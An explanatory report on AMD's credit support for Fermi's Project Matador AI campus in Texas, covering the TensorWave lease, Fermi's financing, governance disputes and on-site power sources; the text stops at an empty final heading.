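# AMD's credit support for Fermi's Project Matador AI campus in Texas

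## The companies and the finance terms behind the agreement

In October 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to provide credit support for the first data center at Project Matador, a campus of power plants and data centers that Fermi Inc. is building in Carson County, Texas, near Amarillo. The data center was to draw 222 megawatts of power, and the cloud company TensorWave had signed a lease on it in August. As far as the published documents show, AMD's role is to use its credit rating to back another company's payments, which makes it easier for Fermi to borrow the money for construction. ServerNews described this as helping Fermi build the campus in the headline of *AMD поможет Fermi построить колоссальный ИИ-кампус Project Matador в Техасе* (2026).

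The lease seems to have lasted only until November. *Fermi получила $200 млн вперёд* (ByteMaster, 2026) reported on 14 November that Fermi had terminated it that week. ByteMaster is an AI agent that writes for the site Eclibra, so its report alone would be weak evidence. But the report is consistent with *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which said on 5 December that the campus's only tenant document was a non-binding letter of intent.

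### Fermi, TensorWave and AMD

Fermi set out to be both a landlord and a power company. AJ Bell's *Fermi shares jump on first binding Matador lease agreement* describes it as a real estate investment trust, a company that owns rental property and largely avoids corporate income tax by paying most of its income to shareholders. Fermi has no revenue yet. According to Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant*, its co-founders were Rick Perry, a former Texas governor and US energy secretary, and Toby Neugebauer, who came from the investment firm Quantum Energy Partners. The company lost its first prospective tenant and then parted with Neugebauer, its first chief executive, before TensorWave signed. In its second-quarter results, Fermi (2026) presented Lee McIntire as the new chief executive and TensorWave as its "first anchor customer", meaning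 the large early tenant whose rent supports the first round of building.

Shih (2026), in *Fermi signs TensorWave for date centre lease in Carson County, Texas*, calls TensorWave a neocloud, meaning a young cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. Older cloud businesses such as Amazon's and Microsoft's also sell storage, databases and other services, so they have other income when demand for chips is weak. TensorWave uses AMD's chips, while many neoclouds buy from Nvidia. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) puts the company's installed capacity in November 2026 at 35 megawatts, less than a sixth of the 222 megawatts in the Fermi lease. AMD also owns part of TensorWave, because its venture arm and the asset manager Magnetar Capital jointly led the company's series B funding round, according to Telecompaper's *TensorWave banks USD 350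 million in series B round*.

AMD designs processors, including the Instinct line of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. One of the largest publicly announced orders for them came from OpenAI. AMD (2025) announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its GPUs over several chip generations, with the first gigawatt to start in the second half of 2026. AMD is the only one of the three companies at Matador with an investment-grade credit rating, and the October Matador agreement relies on that rating.

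### Megawatts, meters and turnkey buildings

The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw, since power limits how many chips a building can run. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady draw of 1.2 kilowatts. A 222-megawatt data center running at full capacity would use as much electricity as 185,000 such homes. Fermi plans 17 gigawatts for the whole campus, three times what New York City typically consumes, according to Bloomberg's *After Firing CEO, Nuclear AI Startup Seeks to Reverse 84% Crash* (2026).

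The 222 megawatts are total facility power, which covers everything the building draws, including the computers, cooling, lighting and losses in transformers and backup systems. Power usage effectiveness is the ratio of total facility power to the power that reaches the computers. At a ratio of 1.3, for example, a 222-megawatt building would leave about 171 megawatts for the servers. ServerNews gives the 222 megawatts as power for the computers, which would make the building considerably bigger than it is. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented the tenant, is a better source and gives the figure as "222 MW of total facility power". AJ Bell's account of Fermi's own announcement uses the same words.

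Holloway (2026), in *Fermi shares jump ~14% on AMD credit support deal*, writes that AMD backed "Phase 1" of the data center build. Fermi also numbers the phases of its power program, which cover different quantities, so "first lease phase" is a clearer name for the 222 megawatts that TensorWave took. TensorWave also held rights to two more data centers, which would have brought the total above 650 megawatts.

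Most data centers buy electricity from a utility, which delivers it over the public grid and bills the customer at a meter. Behind-the-meter power comes from generators on the customer's side of that meter, so it never crosses the public grid. Companies use it to get power sooner, because a large new grid connection can take years. In a release about its alliance with the investment firm Hillcore, Fermi calls the whole campus behind-the-meter, though its list of planned sources includes utility grid power alongside gas, nuclear, solar and batteries. This arrangement is a risk for anyone lending to the first data center, because the building earns nothing without electricity, and the electricity depends on power plants that Fermi, a young company, also has to finance and build.

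TensorWave's lease was for a turnkey data center, which the landlord hands over with power and cooling in place, ready for the tenant's computers. In other leases, the tenant takes bare land with a power connection, or an empty shell, and pays to fit it out. A turnkey lease brings in more rent, but the landlord must pay for the transformers, switchgear and cooling plant before any rent arrives. Fermi had no revenue to cover this large expense, which explains much of its need to borrow.

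### Who was to pay whom

AI developers pay TensorWave to use its chips, either by the hour or under multi-year contracts. TensorWave uses that income to buy its chips, which AMD supplies, and to pay its landlords. At Matador, it was to pay Fermi about $6.5 billion over 15 years for the building, power and cooling, according to Foley & Lardner, or an average of $433 million a year. Fermi would pay for construction and equipment largely with borrowed money, then use the rent to repay its lenders with interest. If developers rent fewer chips than TensorWave counted on, TensorWave may be unable to pay its rent, and Fermi may then be unable to repay its lenders.

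AMD earns money by supplying TensorWave and, as a shareholder, gains if TensorWave does well. The October agreement also made AMD a backup payer, which owes money only if the others in the chain don't pay.

Fermi's earlier statements suggest that AMD's guaranty was meant to cover the rent owed by the tenant, TensorWave, rather than the debts of Fermi, the landlord. In its release of 22 September, Fermi (2026) moved the closing of the TensorWave lease to 31 October "as guaranty discussions continue". If the lease could not close without a guaranty, Fermi most likely wanted better assurance about its rent. A promise to pay Fermi's own creditors would have been a matter between Fermi and its banks, with no obvious reason to hold up the lease. ServerNews, however, writes that AMD would in effect guarantee Fermi's obligations.

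It matters to lenders whether AMD guaranteed TensorWave's rent or Fermi's debts. A tenant ordinarily owes no rent until the landlord delivers the building, and neither does a guarantor of that rent. If Fermi ran out of money before finishing the building, lenders could collect nothing under a rent guarantee, whereas a guarantee of Fermi's debts would repay them in full. On the more likely reading, AMD guaranteed the rent, so it took on the risk that TensorWave could not pay, while Fermi and its lenders kept the risk that Fermi could not build.

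Subsidiaries signed the lease on both sides. AJ Bell names the landlord as Fermi Campus 1 LLC and the tenant as TensorWave TEX1 LLC. Property and energy companies commonly set up a separate company for each project, and a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts. If TensorWave TEX1 had stopped paying, the landlord could have pursued that subsidiary, which might own little beyond the lease and some equipment. The landlord would have had no claim on TensorWave Inc. or AMD unless one of them had separately promised to pay.

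### Why a lender looks first at the tenant

Fermi lacks the years of accounts that an established company can show a bank, so its lenders have to look at the project. Project finance is borrowing against the expected income of a single project. These loans are often non-recourse, meaning that the lender has no claim on the parent company's other assets. Fermi has already borrowed this way, according to Converge Digest, which lists a $500 million non-recourse "warehouse" facility that accompanied the purchase of three large Siemens Energy gas turbines. A warehouse facility is a credit line for buying equipment before permanent financing is in place. If Fermi defaults on such a loan, the lender can take the turbines but generally not the company's other assets.

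A data center in the Texas Panhandle is harder to resell than turbines, which power companies everywhere want. Its value to a lender comes almost entirely from the rent, which depends on the tenant, TensorWave, being able to pay until the loan is repaid. The lender therefore looks at TensorWave's finances before Fermi's.

TensorWave had little money for a lease of this size. The $350 million it raised in its series B round would not have covered one average year under the lease. Its customers' contracts may also be much shorter than its own commitment. On 16 November 2026, TensorWave announced that OpenAI had booked 457 megawatts for six years, the largest deal it has made public. Nexithon Technologies notes that neither company disclosed the sites or the price. There is no reason to connect the deal with Matador, since it was announced after the reported end of the Fermi lease. But a similar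 six-year contract at Matador would have left TensorWave to find other customers for the remaining nine years of a 15-year lease. The chips would also wear out before the lease ended. CoreWeave, a larger neocloud, depreciates its equipment over six years, according to Cape Fear Advisors. On that schedule, a tenant would have to find the money for new chips at least twice during a 15-year lease.

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investment grade means BBB− or higher from the rating agencies S&P and Fitch, or Baa3 or higher from Moody's, and lenders consider default by a company with such a rating unlikely. Many insurers and pension funds, which hold much of the world's long-term lending money, can buy little or no debt rated below that. A landlord whose tenant has an investment-grade rating therefore has more potential lenders and can borrow at a lower interest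 rate.

A guarantee can provide some of that benefit when the tenant has no such rating. It is a contract under which one party pays if another fails to, and it is called a guaranty or a backstop in some of the Matador documents. In a typical data center financing, the landlord pledges both the lease and the guarantee to its lender as security. If the tenant misses its rent, the landlord can claim the money from the guarantor, and if the landlord has defaulted too, the lender can make the claim instead. The lender can then judge the loan partly on the guarantor's credit, though how far depends on the guarantee's terms. A guarantee may cover all of the rent or only a fixed sum, and it may expire years before the lease does. Some guarantees also require the landlord to sue the tenant first, and a project with monthly loan payments can fail before the suit is resolved.

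Cape Fear Advisors collected loan rates that suggest how much a creditworthy backer can lower borrowing costs. CoreWeave pays an effective 7 percent on a loan secured by the equipment that serves Meta, where the lender relies on Meta's contract and has almost no claim on CoreWeave itself. It pays 9 to 15 percent on loans it guarantees with its own, weaker credit. Fermi's turbine and equipment loans cost between 12.3 and 16.9 percent. The comparison is loose because CoreWeave's loans pay for chips and Fermi's for power equipment, and the 15 percent loan dates from July 2023, well before the others. Still, CoreWeave's cheapest term loan is the one backed by another company's promise to pay, and Fermi needed AMD's support to lower its borrowing costs in the same way.

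The interest rate also affects how much a landlord can borrow. The largest loan that n equal yearly payments of P can repay at an interest rate r is P × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r. If all $433 million of TensorWave's average yearly payment went to lenders for 15 years, it would repay a loan of about $3.9 billion at 7 percent, but only about $2.5 billion at 15 percent. Real loans would be smaller in both cases, because the landlord has running costs and lenders want income to exceed the payments by a margin. There is also no public figure for the rate Fermi would have received with AMD's backing. But a difference of well over a billion dollars for the same building and rent can determine whether a company in Fermi's position can build at all.

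## Fermi's first plan and the tenant it lost, January 2025 to August 2026

TensorWave was the second company Fermi tried to sign as its first tenant. The first attempt failed in December 2025, when another company withdrew a promise of up to $150 million for construction. That company had its own investment-grade rating, so its lease probably wouldn't have needed an outside guarantor. Fermi then went eight months without a customer, and for part of that time its founder and board fought over who should run it.

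### A campus on university land

Rick Perry and Toby Neugebauer formed Fermi on 10 January 2025. According to Energy Connects' *Nuclear AI Startup Fermi Promised Land and Ample Power*, Neugebauer is the son of a former Texas congressman and in 1998 co-founded Quantum Energy Partners, a Houston private equity firm focused on oil and gas. The founders planned to build power plants and data centers on the same land.

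Fermi rents most of that land. In May 2025 it signed a 99-year ground lease with the Texas Tech University System, which means it rents bare land and puts up its own buildings. The site lies outside the fence of Pantex, the main US plant for assembling nuclear weapons. Fermi's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, says the lease covers about 4,523 acres and will add another 713 once a federal agency transfers them to the university. The base rent was $1.2 million in the first year, or about $265 an acre. Once Fermi has tenants, it will also owe the university 1 percent of its power revenue, 25 percent of its water revenue and a charge based on the value of the leased buildings.

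The land was cheap, but under the lease Fermi cannot start building data centers until the university gives it a notice to proceed, which it must obtain by 31 December 2026. To get the notice, Fermi must lease at least 200 megawatts to a tenant. TensorWave's 222 megawatts would later narrowly exceed that minimum.

Fermi, which markets itself as Fermi America, announced the project in June 2025 and said it expected one gigawatt online by the end of 2026 (Fermi America, 2025). The full campus was to have 11 gigawatts, split about evenly between gas turbines and nuclear reactors, with solar panels and batteries in support. The later figure of 17 gigawatts assumes that Fermi buys more land and obtains another air permit for gas plants. Fermi also gave the campus a second name, the President Donald Trump Advanced Energy and Intelligence Campus. According to Cleanview, a research firm, Neugebauer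 told investors that Project Matador would be Trump's "first, second, and third great choice" if the president wanted a site ready for building.

Fermi's *Form 10-K* (2026), its first annual report, divides the work into five phases that run to 2038. Phase 0 covered roads, water lines, fencing and the first equipment orders. In Phase 1, Fermi would switch on the first power and open the first buildings. Phase 2 would expand the gas plants to about 2.5 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Phase 3 would add a one-gigawatt reactor, and Phase 4 would add three more reactors and the remaining buildings. Fermi estimated that Phases 0 and 1 would cost more than $3 billion, according to Quartr's *Fermi (FRMI) Q4 2025 earnings summary*.

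Fermi planned mainly to offer powered shells, which are buildings with electricity that tenants fit out largely at their own expense. A shell would have cost Fermi less than the turnkey building it later promised TensorWave.

### Going public without revenue

Fermi's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 1 October 2025, less than nine months after the company was formed. The company sold 32.5 million shares at $21 each, and they closed that day at $32.53. Bloomberg's *Rick Perry’s REIT Fermi Surges 55% After $683 Million IPO* (2025) put its market value at about $19.3 billion. The banks underwriting the sale then bought another 4.875 million shares under an option. This brought gross proceeds to $785 million, according to AJ Bell's *Fermi kicks off Matador build with ‘strong’ third-quarter foundation*. After the underwriters' discounts and commissions, Fermi received $745.6 million.

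Blum (2025), in *Rick Perry’s AI power startup Fermi already has a $16 billion market*, noted on 10 October that the company had reached a $16 billion market value without revenue or any announced customer. Market value is the share price multiplied by all the shares, and Fermi had sold only about 6 percent of its shares to the public. It could not spend the paper value of the other 94 percent on turbines or buildings. The cash it raised was about a quarter of what it expected to need for Phases 0 and 1. Fermi meant to borrow much of the rest against individual parts of the project, and it needed a lease to borrow against the data centers.

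### The letter of intent and the $150 million

On 19 September 2025, twelve days before its shares began trading, Fermi signed a non-binding letter of intent with a company interested in leasing part of the Matador site. Fermi called the company the "First Tenant" and described it only as having an investment-grade rating.

In a letter of intent, a landlord and a tenant set out the main terms they expect to agree on, such as the space, rent and timetable, so that their lawyers can draft a lease. If the letter is non-binding, neither side owes the other anything under those terms until both sign the lease. If the tenant withdraws before then, the landlord cannot sue for rent. A lender cannot use the letter as security either, because it gives the landlord no right to payment.

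Some clauses in such a letter can still be binding, most often those on confidentiality and exclusivity. The exclusivity period in Fermi's letter ended at midnight on 9 December. In a filing three days later, Fermi told investors it had begun talks with several other potential tenants after that date. It therefore seems to have forgone such talks for nearly twelve weeks without getting a promise of rent in return.

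On 3 November the First Tenant signed its one agreement that involved money, promising to advance up to $150 million for early construction if Fermi met certain conditions. Utilities often ask large new customers for such advances to help pay for the lines and equipment that will serve them. The advance would have covered only about 5 percent of the cost of Phases 0 and 1. It probably helped Fermi more by showing other investors that a highly rated company was preparing to put its own money into the site.

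On 11 December, two days after the exclusivity period ended, the First Tenant terminated the advance agreement. Fermi had not drawn any of the money. It announced the termination the next morning and said lease talks were continuing. In its annual report the following March, Fermi still described itself as negotiating with the First Tenant.

Fermi's shares closed down 33.8 percent on the news, at $10.09, according to Glancy Law's *Fermi Inc*, a page on which the law firm sought investors for a suit against the company. Some reports said the shares lost nearly half their value, but that was true only in premarket trading, when few shares change hands. Stocktwits' *Rick Perry-Backed Fermi America Shares Plunge After Losing Out On $150M Funding* reported a premarket drop of over 46 percent.

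The shares had also been falling for weeks before the tenant withdrew. On 5 December, before anyone outside the talks knew that the tenant was leaving, they were 53% below their first-day closing price. By the end of the year they were 75% below it.

Fermi has never confirmed who the First Tenant was. On 17 December, Business Insider reported, citing Neugebauer, that Amazon had been in talks to become the first tenant. Fermi denied the report the same day. According to Reuters' *Fermi denies report that Amazon was prospective tenant in stalled project* (2025), a Fermi spokesperson said that the company and Neugebauer "categorically deny" the claim, and Amazon did not immediately comment. Some later coverage, including Bisnow's *Trump-Linked Data Center REIT Fermi Faces Doubts About Its Future*, presents Amazon's withdrawal as fact. Amazon would fit the description of a highly rated company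 that needs data centers, but so would several others, and the only named source has disowned the statement.

### The shareholder suit

On 5 January 2026, an investor sued Fermi, some of its directors and officers, and some of the underwriters in federal court in New York. *Lupia v. Fermi Inc.* is a proposed class action for people who bought the shares between 1 October and 11 December 2025, or who can trace their shares to the public offering. According to the complaint, Fermi misled investors about tenants' demand for the site, the funding arrangements and the risk that the First Tenant would withdraw its money. Bisnow reports that the investors also accuse Fermi of hiding how far its future depended on one tentative customer.

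The complaint relies on two laws. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers recover losses from a company whose offering documents contained a material misstatement, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also covers what executives said after the offering, but investors who use it must show that the defendants acted knowingly or recklessly.

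Fermi says the claims are without merit and that it will defend itself. It has a reasonable point about the letter of intent, which it had disclosed as non-binding. The investors may have a stronger case over what Fermi said about its timetable. Neugebauer had promised to announce a tenant before the end of 2025, according to E&E News' *CEO’s exit casts doubt on massive Texas data center plan*, and in November the company still said it was on track for a gigawatt by the end of 2026. When Fermi filed its quarterly report in mid-May 2026, the case was pending and the company said it could not estimate a possible loss.

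In a separate Texas case, a company is seeking at least $5.985 million from Fermi and several others over a broker's commission on six gas turbines. The court has set the trial for May 2027. The seller of the turbines agreed to cover Fermi for such claims.

### Giving up the 2026 target

In its public offering documents, Fermi planned for about 1.1 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It dropped that target in the annual report it filed on 30 March 2026, saying that it had not signed a binding lease and that Texas regulators had not issued its air permit until 25 February. Fermi had paused further development in early February, saying that it wanted to time its spending to the permit's arrival.

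The missing lease was the bigger problem. By the time Fermi dropped the target, it had the permit but still no loan for the first data center. Lenders wanted a lease before they would finance construction, but a landlord that has not started building has a harder time convincing tenants that it will deliver on time. Fermi kept its next goal of about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2027, but made it depend on financing and on tenants being ready.

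Analysts pressed the company about tenants on its earnings call that day. Neugebauer said Fermi was signing new letters of intent but could not give details until they were final, according to Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026). After the First Tenant's exit, more letters of intent were weak evidence of progress. Neugebauer conceded to Axios that the project could not go forward without a tenant, but also said that the question of tenants "isn't a problem" for the company.

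### The fight over the board

On 17 April 2026, the board removed Neugebauer as president and chief executive, but he stayed on as an employee and a director. The board put Jacobo Ortiz Blanes, the chief operating officer, and Anna Bofa in charge as co-presidents while it looked for a permanent successor. Miles Everson, the chief financial officer, resigned two days later. He remained a director because a trust in the name of Melissa A. Neugebauer had used its nomination rights to put him on the board.

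On 30 April, the board fired Neugebauer for cause, meaning for misconduct or a breach of his contract. It said he had violated his employment agreement and company policies. Under that agreement, he also lost his seat on the board. Neugebauer sued the next day, arguing that only shareholders could remove a director. He had also asked a Dallas court for permission to question several people under oath, including his co-founder Perry, about possible claims that included fraud.

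The two sides settled part of the dispute on 4 May. Neugebauer withdrew his request for an emergency order, on condition that the board consider Larry Kellerman, Fermi's head of power, for the vacant seat. A company Neugebauer controls nominated Kellerman, and the board appointed him the same day. Neugebauer kept his right to sue over his dismissal.

Neugebauer then took his case to the shareholders in a proxy contest, asking them to vote for directors of his choosing. Quartr lists a 21 May appeal for a new board that would "pursue all options for maximizing value", a phrase that usually includes selling the company. Fermi's board had already rejected a sale. In a statement that Energy Connects quotes, it said a sale would not serve the project's momentum, its potential tenants or long-term value for shareholders. The board also changed the company's bylaws in May, and on 3 June it urged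 shareholders to vote down Neugebauer's proposals.

Neugebauer had not won control by mid-August. Marius Haas, who became chairman when the board removed Neugebauer, still held that post when Fermi published its second-quarter results on 13 August. The company was still independent, and its new chief executive was Lee McIntire, one of the directors Neugebauer had sued in May.

The dispute took up management's time while Fermi was working to a public deadline. Bloomberg's *Fermi Plans to Hire New CEO and Secure Tenant Within 90 Days* (2026) reported that Fermi had promised on 14 May to sign a binding tenant agreement and hire a chief executive within 90 days. Morningstar's *Fermi reports "uptick" in interest at Project Matador energy campus* quotes Haas adding three more aims: managing cash carefully, forming partnerships to speed up construction, and delivering power to the site. Fermi met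 its hiring and tenant goals with McIntire's appointment and the TensorWave lease. But any prospective tenant could see the deadline, which cannot have helped Fermi bargain over rent or guarantees.

### Losses and the July convertible notes

Fermi lost $188.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, after losing $486.4 million in 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi America Resets Timeline for Project Matador*. These losses are a poor guide to its need for cash, because $134 million of the first-quarter loss was pay in shares and another $24.8 million came from repaying a loan early. Day-to-day operations used only $7.3 million in cash, while Fermi spent $441.2 million on equipment and the site. At the end of March it had $207.5 million in cash, plus $35.8 million that it could use only for set purposes.

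US accounting rules require a company to check whether it can pay what it will owe over the coming year. In its May report, Fermi found that it did not have enough cash, which raised "substantial doubt" about whether it could stay in business. It concluded that its plans removed the doubt, because it could draw on loans it had already arranged, put off spending until it had a tenant and, if necessary, sell some of its equipment.

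In July Fermi raised more money by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. It issued $375 million of them on 14 July, at 5 percent interest and due in 2031 (Fermi, 2026). The buyers also had an option on another $56.25 million. Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that advised the underwriters, includes the full option in its figure of $431.25 million for the offering. Interest on the first $375 million is $18.75 million a year. Fermi paid more than 10 percent on its equipment loans, and the note buyers accepted a lower rate because they could also gain from a rise in the share price.

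Existing shareholders bear part of the cost of that chance through dilution, the reduction in each existing share's claim on the company when new shares are issued. According to Fermi (2026), the conversion price was about $9.52 a share, 30 percent above the market price of $7.32. At that price, holders of $375 million in notes could claim about 39.4 million new shares. Fermi had about 638 million shares in May, so full conversion would increase the total by 6 percent and reduce a 1 percent stake to 0.94 percent.

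Fermi bought some protection against dilution with a capped call, options on its own shares whose payout grows as the share price rises from $9.52 to $14.64. If the shares reached $12, the noteholders would receive stock worth about $98 million more than they had lent, and the options would pay Fermi about the same amount. At $20, the noteholders would gain about $413 million, but the options would pay only $202 million. The other shareholders would bear the remaining $211 million, equivalent to Fermi giving away 10.6 million shares. These figures assume that the options cover all the shares behind the notes, as Morningstar's *Fermi shares drop as sells USD375 million in convertibles* describes.

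If the share price stays below $9.52, the holders have no reason to convert, and Fermi will have to repay the $375 million in cash in 2031. The notes are unsecured, so their holders have no direct claim on the turbines.

### What lenders accepted as security

Without a tenant, Fermi could borrow only from note buyers, who stood to gain if its share price rose, and from lenders with claims on its equipment. At the end of March 2026 it owed the equipment lenders $439.1 million, almost all of it for turbines and high-voltage gear that they could sell if Fermi defaulted. None of that debt was for a data center. Fermi had a 99-year lease on the site, an air permit and turbines on order, but it could not show lenders that anyone would pay rent on a building.

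The equipment lenders also wanted a tenant. Under the original terms of the largest loan, from the Japanese bank MUFG, the bank's agent could start seeking other buyers for the turbines if Fermi had not signed tenants for at least 400 megawatts within nine months (by 10 November 2026). TensorWave's 222 megawatts alone would not have been enough. Keystone, which financed the high-voltage equipment, could demand early repayment if Fermi had no approved customer agreement by the end of the year.

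A signed lease would not satisfy a construction lender if the tenant might be unable to pay. Fermi said in its annual report that it might ask tenants without an investment-grade rating for larger prepayments, guarantees or other credit support from third parties. About four months later, it signed TensorWave, which had no such rating.

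## Power, permits and water for the site, 2025 to August 2026

TensorWave's building would need 222 megawatts from late 2027. When TensorWave signed its lease in August 2026, Project Matador had gas and water lines and an air permit, but no commercial power. Most of the turbines Fermi had bought were in Houston, about 600 miles away by road.

Fermi's headline totals make the campus sound further along than it is. In its second-quarter results, Fermi reported 1.5 gigawatts of "landed power assets", but the Siemens turbines that had arrived by ship total just over 1 gigawatt. In its annual report, Fermi had reached 1.5 gigawatts by adding leased mobile units, three older turbines under refurbishment and 200 megawatts of grid power that a utility had agreed to supply.

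The table separates what Fermi had from what it had ordered or only planned. Sizes are output at the site's elevation if Fermi has published that figure.

| Source | Size | Owner and funding | Status in August 2026 | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | 86 MW, rising to 200 MW | Southwestern Public Service; Fermi pays for supply | Contract signed, lines connected | Late 2026 for 86 MW; October 2027 at the latest for the rest |
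| Seven GE TM2500 mobile turbines | 132 MW | Mobile Power Solutions; Fermi pays rent until 2045 | On lease | 2027 |
| Three used GE 6B turbines | 114 MW | Fermi | In refurbishment in Houston as of March | 2027 |
| Six Siemens SGT-800 turbines | 300 MW | Fermi | In Houston since February | 2027 |
| Three Siemens SGT6-5000F turbines | 720 MW | Fermi, with a $500 million MUFG loan | In Houston since July | 2028–29 |
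| Six more SGT-800 turbines | 300 MW | Fermi, with a $165 million CSG loan | On order | Delivery during 2028 |
| Hillcore power plant | 2,600 MW | Hillcore and its partners | Framework agreement only | First 350 MW within 24 months of the order to start |
| Other solar and batteries | No fixed size | Outside developers for solar | Planned | No date |
| Four Westinghouse AP1000 reactors | About 1,000 MW each | Fermi; no construction funding | License application under review | 2032 for the first |

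### Grid power

Southwestern Public Service, a subsidiary of the utility Xcel Energy, agreed in December 2025 to supply up to 200 megawatts. Deliveries were to begin with 86 megawatts in January 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi America Secures Up to 200MW for 11GW Project Matador*. By March, Fermi expected the first 86 megawatts in the second half of the year. In May, Fermi (2026) announced that both transmission connections were in place but still expected delivery "later this year". In August it reported only that work with Xcel was continuing.

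The contract sets a firmer deadline for the other 114 megawatts, 1 October 2027. Fermi hoped to have them by the end of 2026 but warned that regulators or the utility's work schedule could delay them until 2027.

Fermi calls this supply "interruptible" in its annual report. Utilities use the term for power they may cut off when their grid runs short, usually in return for a lower price. A data center relying on it alone would have to shut down at those times, so Fermi needs its own turbines even if the utility delivers on schedule.

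On the August earnings call, Jacobo Ortiz Blanes, the chief operating officer, told analysts that Fermi was "not dependent on the grid", according to Fermi's *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That may become true of the whole campus, but it overstates Fermi's independence in the first lease phase. The utility's 200 megawatts could cover 90 percent of the building's demand and was the only supply with a contractual deadline before the end of 2027. Ortiz correctly noted that the site lies outside ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas. It belongs instead to the Southwest Power Pool, which matters for the restrictions on data centers that Texas took up later in the year.

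With some exceptions, Texas law reserves retail electricity sales in a utility's territory for that utility. Fermi therefore plans to include power in tenants' leases and base rent on the kilowatts each tenant reserves. It has told investors that the rules for such arrangements are still changing and that state or federal regulators may review them.

### The turbines for 2027

Fermi planned to run three groups of gas turbines in 2027, alongside the grid supply. Its original schedule was much faster. According to Fortune (2025), Fermi planned in October 2025 to produce the first gas power in spring 2026, using refurbished machines and unused turbines from failed projects. Buying these let Fermi avoid the long queue for new turbines.

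The seven TM2500s are mobile generators built around an aircraft-type engine. They start quickly and need little construction, but burn more fuel per unit of electricity than larger turbines. Power Technology reported that the units would arrive in late 2025 and start running in early 2026. *Leases*, a note to Fermi's 2025 accounts, later gave the delivery date as the first half of 2026.

The rental terms leave Fermi little room for further delay. If Fermi has not collected a unit by the agreed deadline, the lease on that unit starts anyway. Fermi cannot cancel for convenience, and if it defaulted, it would owe nearly all the remaining payments, which run to 2045. It had prepaid $33.7 million, $10 million in cash and the rest in shares.

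The three GE 6B turbines are used machines that a workshop in Houston was restoring to factory standard. Together they should provide 114 megawatts.

The six Siemens SGT-800s are new and matter most for the first building. They reached Houston in February 2026 on seven ships, in 165 containers from four countries, according to Fermi's *Shareholder Letter FY 2025*. Fermi used a foreign-trade zone, where importers can store goods before paying duty, and withdrew some of the equipment after one set of US tariffs ended and before new ones began.

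Fermi would run all three groups in simple cycle at first. In a simple-cycle plant, a turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator, then releases the exhaust at several hundred degrees. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine, which yields more electricity from the same gas. A simple-cycle plant typically burns about 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, against about 7 million for combined cycle. Fermi accepts the higher fuel use because the steam equipment takes longer to build. The tenant will bear more of the extra fuel cost than Fermi, since Fermi passes its fuel costs on.

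All of these turbines will produce less at Matador than their manufacturers' ratings, because the site is roughly 3,500 feet above sea level. The air there is thinner, so a turbine takes in less oxygen and can burn less gas. The TM2500s have a combined rating of 157.5 megawatts, but Fermi expects 132. The six SGT-800s are rated at 478 megawatts in combined cycle under standard test conditions, but should produce about 300 in simple cycle at the site.

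By August, Fermi had finished excavation for all six SGT-800s. At the end of June, it had signed an agreement with the contractor Primoris to design and build the rest of the plant, including the foundations, underground utilities and electrical connections. But the two companies still had to negotiate the final construction contract, according to Holland & Knight (2026), the law firm that advised Fermi.

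### Can these sources supply 222 megawatts?

Fermi gave two schedules for power on 13 August. In its results release, it expected about 200 megawatts of commercial power within six months, or by mid-February 2027. On the call that morning, Ortiz told analysts to expect the first 210 megawatts on 1 July 2027 and 640 megawatts by the fourth quarter. The figure in the release may refer to the grid supply, which is also 200 megawatts, but Fermi did not explain why the schedules differed. It also gave no breakdown of the 640 megawatts. The sources it listed for 2027 add up to 746 megawatts with the grid and 546 without it.

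Either total would be ample for TensorWave's first building. The outcome depends on which sources are ready.

| Sources running | Output | Compared with 222 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid supply alone | 200 MW | 22 MW short |
| First grid block and mobile turbines | 218 MW | 4 MW short |
| Full grid supply and mobile turbines | 332 MW | 110 MW over |
| Mobile and GE 6B turbines, no grid | 246 MW | 24 MW over |
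| All three turbine groups, no grid | 546 MW | 324 MW over |

With the full grid supply and the mobile units, Fermi could run the building in ordinary conditions before it had installed any large turbines. If the SGT-800s are late and the utility interrupts its supply, Fermi would have a margin of 24 megawatts. Each GE 6B produces 38 megawatts, so the failure of one would leave the building short of power.

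A data center needs spare generating units because turbines stop for maintenance and sometimes break down. A small private grid has few other generators to make up the loss. If demand exceeds supply for more than a moment, the current's frequency falls and protective equipment starts disconnecting customers. Engineers therefore usually plan for the loss of at least the largest unit.

Each of the six SGT-800s produces about 50 megawatts, so the building needs five and the sixth is a spare. If each one is unexpectedly out of service 1 percent of the time, and the failures are unrelated, two or more would be out together about 0.15 percent of the time (1 − 0.99⁶ − 6 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵). The SGT-800s would therefore be unable to carry the full load for about 13 hours a year.

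The risk is higher during planned maintenance, when one unit is out and the other five must all run. The chance that at least one of those five fails at any given moment is about 5 percent. A fault in the gas supply could also stop all six units, and then only the grid would help. So Fermi would need some of the other sources as backup, even though six SGT-800s can produce well over 222 megawatts.

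On paper, Fermi had secured enough equipment for the first lease phase, but it still needed money to move the equipment to Carson County and install it. Marius Haas, the chairman, told analysts that the guaranty would come first and project financing second, which "triggers our ability to go move everything to the site". Even if both had been in place by the end of October 2026, Fermi would have had only eight months to meet its July date. The mobile turbines could probably be ready in that time, but the SGT-800s were a harder task because a permanent plant of that size usually takes at least a year to build.

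TensorWave's two expansion options would raise the requirement to about 650 megawatts. That is more than all the turbines planned for 2027 could produce, so the later buildings would also need Fermi's larger machines.

### The larger turbines and the equipment loans

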